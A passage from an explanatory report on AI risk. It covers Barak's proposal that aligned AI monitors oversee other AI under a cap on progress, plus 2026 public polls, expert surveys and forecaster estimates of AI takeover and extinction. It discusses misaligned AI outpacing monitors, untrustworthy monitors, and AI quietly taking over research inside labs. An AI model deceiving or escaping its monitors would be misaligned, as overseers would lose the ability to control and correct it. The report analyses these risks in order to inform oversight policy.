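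Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, wants people to stay in charge with help from AI. In his plan, as Mowshowitz describes it, AI systems would monitor other AI systems on people's behalf, so no single person would have to understand everything. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. But the monitors would need to be trustworthy, and people would still need a way to verify that they are. People would also have to be able to act on warnings in time. Barak expects the world to lose control quickly on its current path.

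His plan therefore also needs a limit on the pace of progress. Suppose AI's abilities double every 3.6 months, the rate METR found for time horizons, while people's ability to supervise it doubles every six. After three years, AI will have improved 1,024-fold and supervision only 64-fold, a 16-fold gap. If a cap slows AI to one doubling every 7.2 months, AI will have improved 32-fold, half as much as supervision. Nobody can measure either quantity this precisely, but any plan to supervise rapidly improving AI depends on how the two rates compare. Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce the cap. Amodei's proposed wait between models would be a crude version of one.

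These replies are stronger together, because a cap gives supervisors time and a variety of systems makes it harder for one failure to disable all the monitors. They still might not last, since an agreement to slow down has to survive every change of government in every country that could break it.

Mowshowitz's own alternative, a ban on superintelligence, has the same weakness, because every capable country would need to keep its word while some saw an advantage in cheating. A ban may be easier to check, since inspectors can look for large collections of chips more easily than they can judge whether a president understood the advice he followed. But if competition is strong enough to destroy every form of human control, it is hard to see why a ban would survive. If governments can enforce a ban, they can probably enforce a cap too, which makes human control with a cap less hopeless than Mowshowitz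 suggests.

Governments would need to know how much authority AI already had before they could enforce rules on handing it over. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants AI companies to report to the government how much of their own research and development they have automated. Without such reports, a company could complete a handover inside its own laboratory, with AI choosing the experiments and training the next model, before any parliament had debated the subject.

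## What surveys of the public and of experts show

On 8 October 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a survey of 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, while 8 per cent wanted it to go faster. Eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties.

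"Human control" can mean many things. Someone who wants it might still accept software that denies someone a pension, as long as an official can overrule the decision.

### The pace of development

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares the AP-NORC result with polls by Quinnipiac University, CBS News, Fox News and *The Economist*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a sixth poll.

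| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Americans surveyed | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated | 77% |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI technology is developing too fast | 64% |
| Pew | 17–23 February | Adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
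| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow development | 55% |

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the break-ins of July 2026. It is harder to tell whether the break-ins made more people think so. The share who held this view was almost the same in Pew's February survey as in AP-NORC's September survey, but 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75 per cent said "too quickly".

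Europeans seem much calmer. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 32.7 per cent said technological change was too fast and 19.9 per cent said it was too slow. But that question was about technology in general, and IE asked it before the incidents of 2026.

### How wording changed one result

The highest and lowest figures in the table come from polls taken about a week apart. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated". CBS asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, and did not mention safety.

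| What companies should do | Quinnipiac | CBS/YouGov |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 30% | 12% |
| Slow down | 47% | 43% |
| Keep the current pace | 14% | 37% |
| Speed up | 5% | 7% |

The totals for stopping or slowing down differ by 22 percentage points. Given the two polls' margins of error, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. Eighteen of the 22 points come from the first row. This makes sense because Quinnipiac's option to stop includes a reason and an end point, whereas CBS's could last forever. Somebody who wants a safety check but not a permanent ban could easily choose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll and "slow down" or even "keep the current pace" in CBS's.

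The wording may not explain the whole gap, since the polls also reached people in different ways. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to ask each version of the question to a random half of the same sample. Meanwhile, a campaigner can truthfully say that three quarters of Americans want AI companies to stop or slow down, and a lobbyist that barely more than half do.

### The threat to humanity

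In the same September survey, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The phrase "could potentially" is easy to agree with, and people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

Two other polls asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a *Politico* poll of over 2,000 adults, also from September. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 per cent were "almost certain" that it could. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which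 27 per cent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Some of the difference may be due to the break-ins, which happened between the two polls, but a "moderate" chance also means a much lower probability than "likely".

When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A forced choice can obscure how many people fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

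Fear that AI will end humanity has also become partisan. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals may have paid more attention to the evidence, or they may have reacted to a Republican president who rejected a slowdown. His position may also have led conservatives who trust him to discount the warnings.

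### Why the fear may not decide votes

Only 6 per cent of the voters in *The Argument*'s poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not put it in their top two. About 2 per cent expected extinction and did put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. That made them only slightly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

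People who say AI is likely to cause human extinction may still rank food prices as a more important issue, for several possible reasons. Some may have said "likely" without much thought, since their answer to a pollster has no consequences for them. Others may expect extinction in the distant future, or believe that no politician can prevent it. Voters may also see little difference between the parties on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21 per cent the Republicans, but 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job, so even a serious fear of AI would give that last group no reason to prefer one party.

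AI may be starting to matter more to voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published a few days before the November midterms, reported a study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But opposition in a poll doesn't show how much weight the issue carries when people vote. A better test would be whether candidates who support strict AI laws do better than similar candidates who don't.

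### AI in government

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies present as success. Teslo (2026) published the results in November in *Building an unpopular world*. Sixty-eight per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent had a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Only 20 per cent welcomed a world without work.

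Teslo concludes that Americans reject AI even when it goes right. The results suggest that a referendum on handing government over to AI would be hard to win, but they do not quite establish her conclusion. Alexander's argument assumes that people know the AI is aligned. A respondent who hears "run by superintelligent AI" may doubt that such an AI would be kind, and so may be rejecting that risk rather than the utopia itself. A pollster could test this by asking the same people whether they would accept AI rule if it had already governed another country well for 20 years. Some would still refuse because they value self-government for its own sake.

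In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. NBC Washington reported that 51 per cent of Europeans and 75 per cent of Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60 per cent of Americans were opposed. Support among Europeans aged 25 to 34 was over 60 per cent, according to The Living Library.

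The European average hid large differences between countries. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* reports that 69 per cent of respondents in Britain, 56 per cent in the Netherlands and 54 per cent in Germany opposed the idea. The survey averaged about 250 people per country, so each national figure could easily be off by six points, and Germany may have been evenly split.

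The question also combined two proposals, fewer politicians and more AI. A Spanish voter who is sick of her parliament and would happily leave half of its seats empty, but has no particular opinion of algorithms, could only express her view of politicians by saying yes. In Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021), Oscar Jonsson, an academic director at the centre that ran the survey, points to this kind of discontent, describing a decades-long decline of belief in democracy and a general perception that politics is getting worse. Distrust makes an untested alternative look good because people compare it with the politicians they know, whereas Blue Rose asked people to picture life under AI rule.

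IE's later surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show whether Europeans have changed their minds. Apolitical reports that in 2024, 34 per cent of young Europeans said they would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf. In the same survey, 79 per cent of Europeans were comfortable with AI helping people find jobs and 77 per cent supported using it to manage city traffic. However, India Education Diary's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections* notes that they opposed its use in parole decisions. In the 2025 report, 90 per cent preferred a human boss to a flawless AI. People seem to like AI that provides a service and dislike AI that has power over them, roughly the distinction Amodei drew between completing a task and governing.

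### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Experts are more optimistic than the public about AI in general. In Pew's 2025 comparison, 56 per cent of the American AI experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. But many experts also take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously.

The largest survey of researchers' views on whether AI threatens human survival is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues. In autumn 2023 they received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked random subsets of these respondents to estimate the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at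 about 16 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers.

Another subset got a narrower question, about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Any such catastrophe would also be caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than the outcome in the broader question. Yet the median answer was 10 per cent, twice the 5 per cent for the broader one. Mentioning a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Since answers can be inconsistent by this much, the difference between 5 and 10 per cent means little.

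About 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future, or busy people who build it may be less willing. Building AI also doesn't make someone an expert on how governments or armies would respond to it. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The experts who knew least about such ideas tended to be the least concerned. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may go looking for them.

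Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy rather than knowledge of one field. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events) spend months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. These were their median probabilities for AI-caused disasters by 2100.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
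|---|---|---|
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

The specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. When the question was about the deaths of a tenth of humanity instead, the specialists' estimate was four times as high and the superforecasters' more than five times as high. Two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 3 per cent and 12 per cent may therefore be disagreeing about what counts as a catastrophe.

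The months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Superforecasters could argue that specialists choose their field because they are worried about it, and then spend their time with people who agree. Specialists could answer that a good record on elections and oil prices is little guide to forecasting an event with no precedent. When the institute later checked the forecasts that had come due, it found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. This makes the superforecasters' very low estimates of extinction risk less reassuring. But people who did better on the short-term questions did not hold systematically different views about extinction, so the results do not show which group is right about that risk.

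The institute has since started a panel of several hundred experts who regularly answer new questions. In the first results, published in November 2025, they gave a 23 per cent chance that progress by 2030 would most resemble the fastest of three scenarios. This is more useful than a single survey because the same people answer over time, so a change in the results is less likely to come from a change in who responded.

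### Individual warnings

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that people did not know how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). In late 2024, Hinton had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. Teslo cites a figure above 10 per cent from Anthropic's head of alignment and reports that many people in San Francisco say 10 per cent or more. Carlsmith's revised overall estimate was also above 10 per cent.

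These numbers are personal probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes something, given what they know. Two well-informed people can reasonably give very different ones. An insurer who says that one house in 1,000 will burn down this year can rely on counts of past fires, but there is no such record for superintelligence. Averaging thousands of personal probabilities produces a summary of opinion rather than a measurement of the risk, particularly when the people have read the same books and talked to each other. So when Teslo writes that the public is being asked to accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction, she is relying on the beliefs of the people building AI, as she acknowledges.

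Personal probabilities can still be reliable or unreliable. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 200 unrelated events and about 20 of them happen, people have some reason to trust her next 10 per cent forecast. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to score them.

A single "probability of doom" can mislead, because the estimate depends on which event a person has in mind. In 2023, for example, Christiano gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, but a 46 per cent chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

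His 2026 warning gives a deadline but no probability. If "high risk" meant 30 per cent, he would still expect the three years to pass without a takeover, so reaching November 2029 without one would be only weak evidence that he had been wrong.
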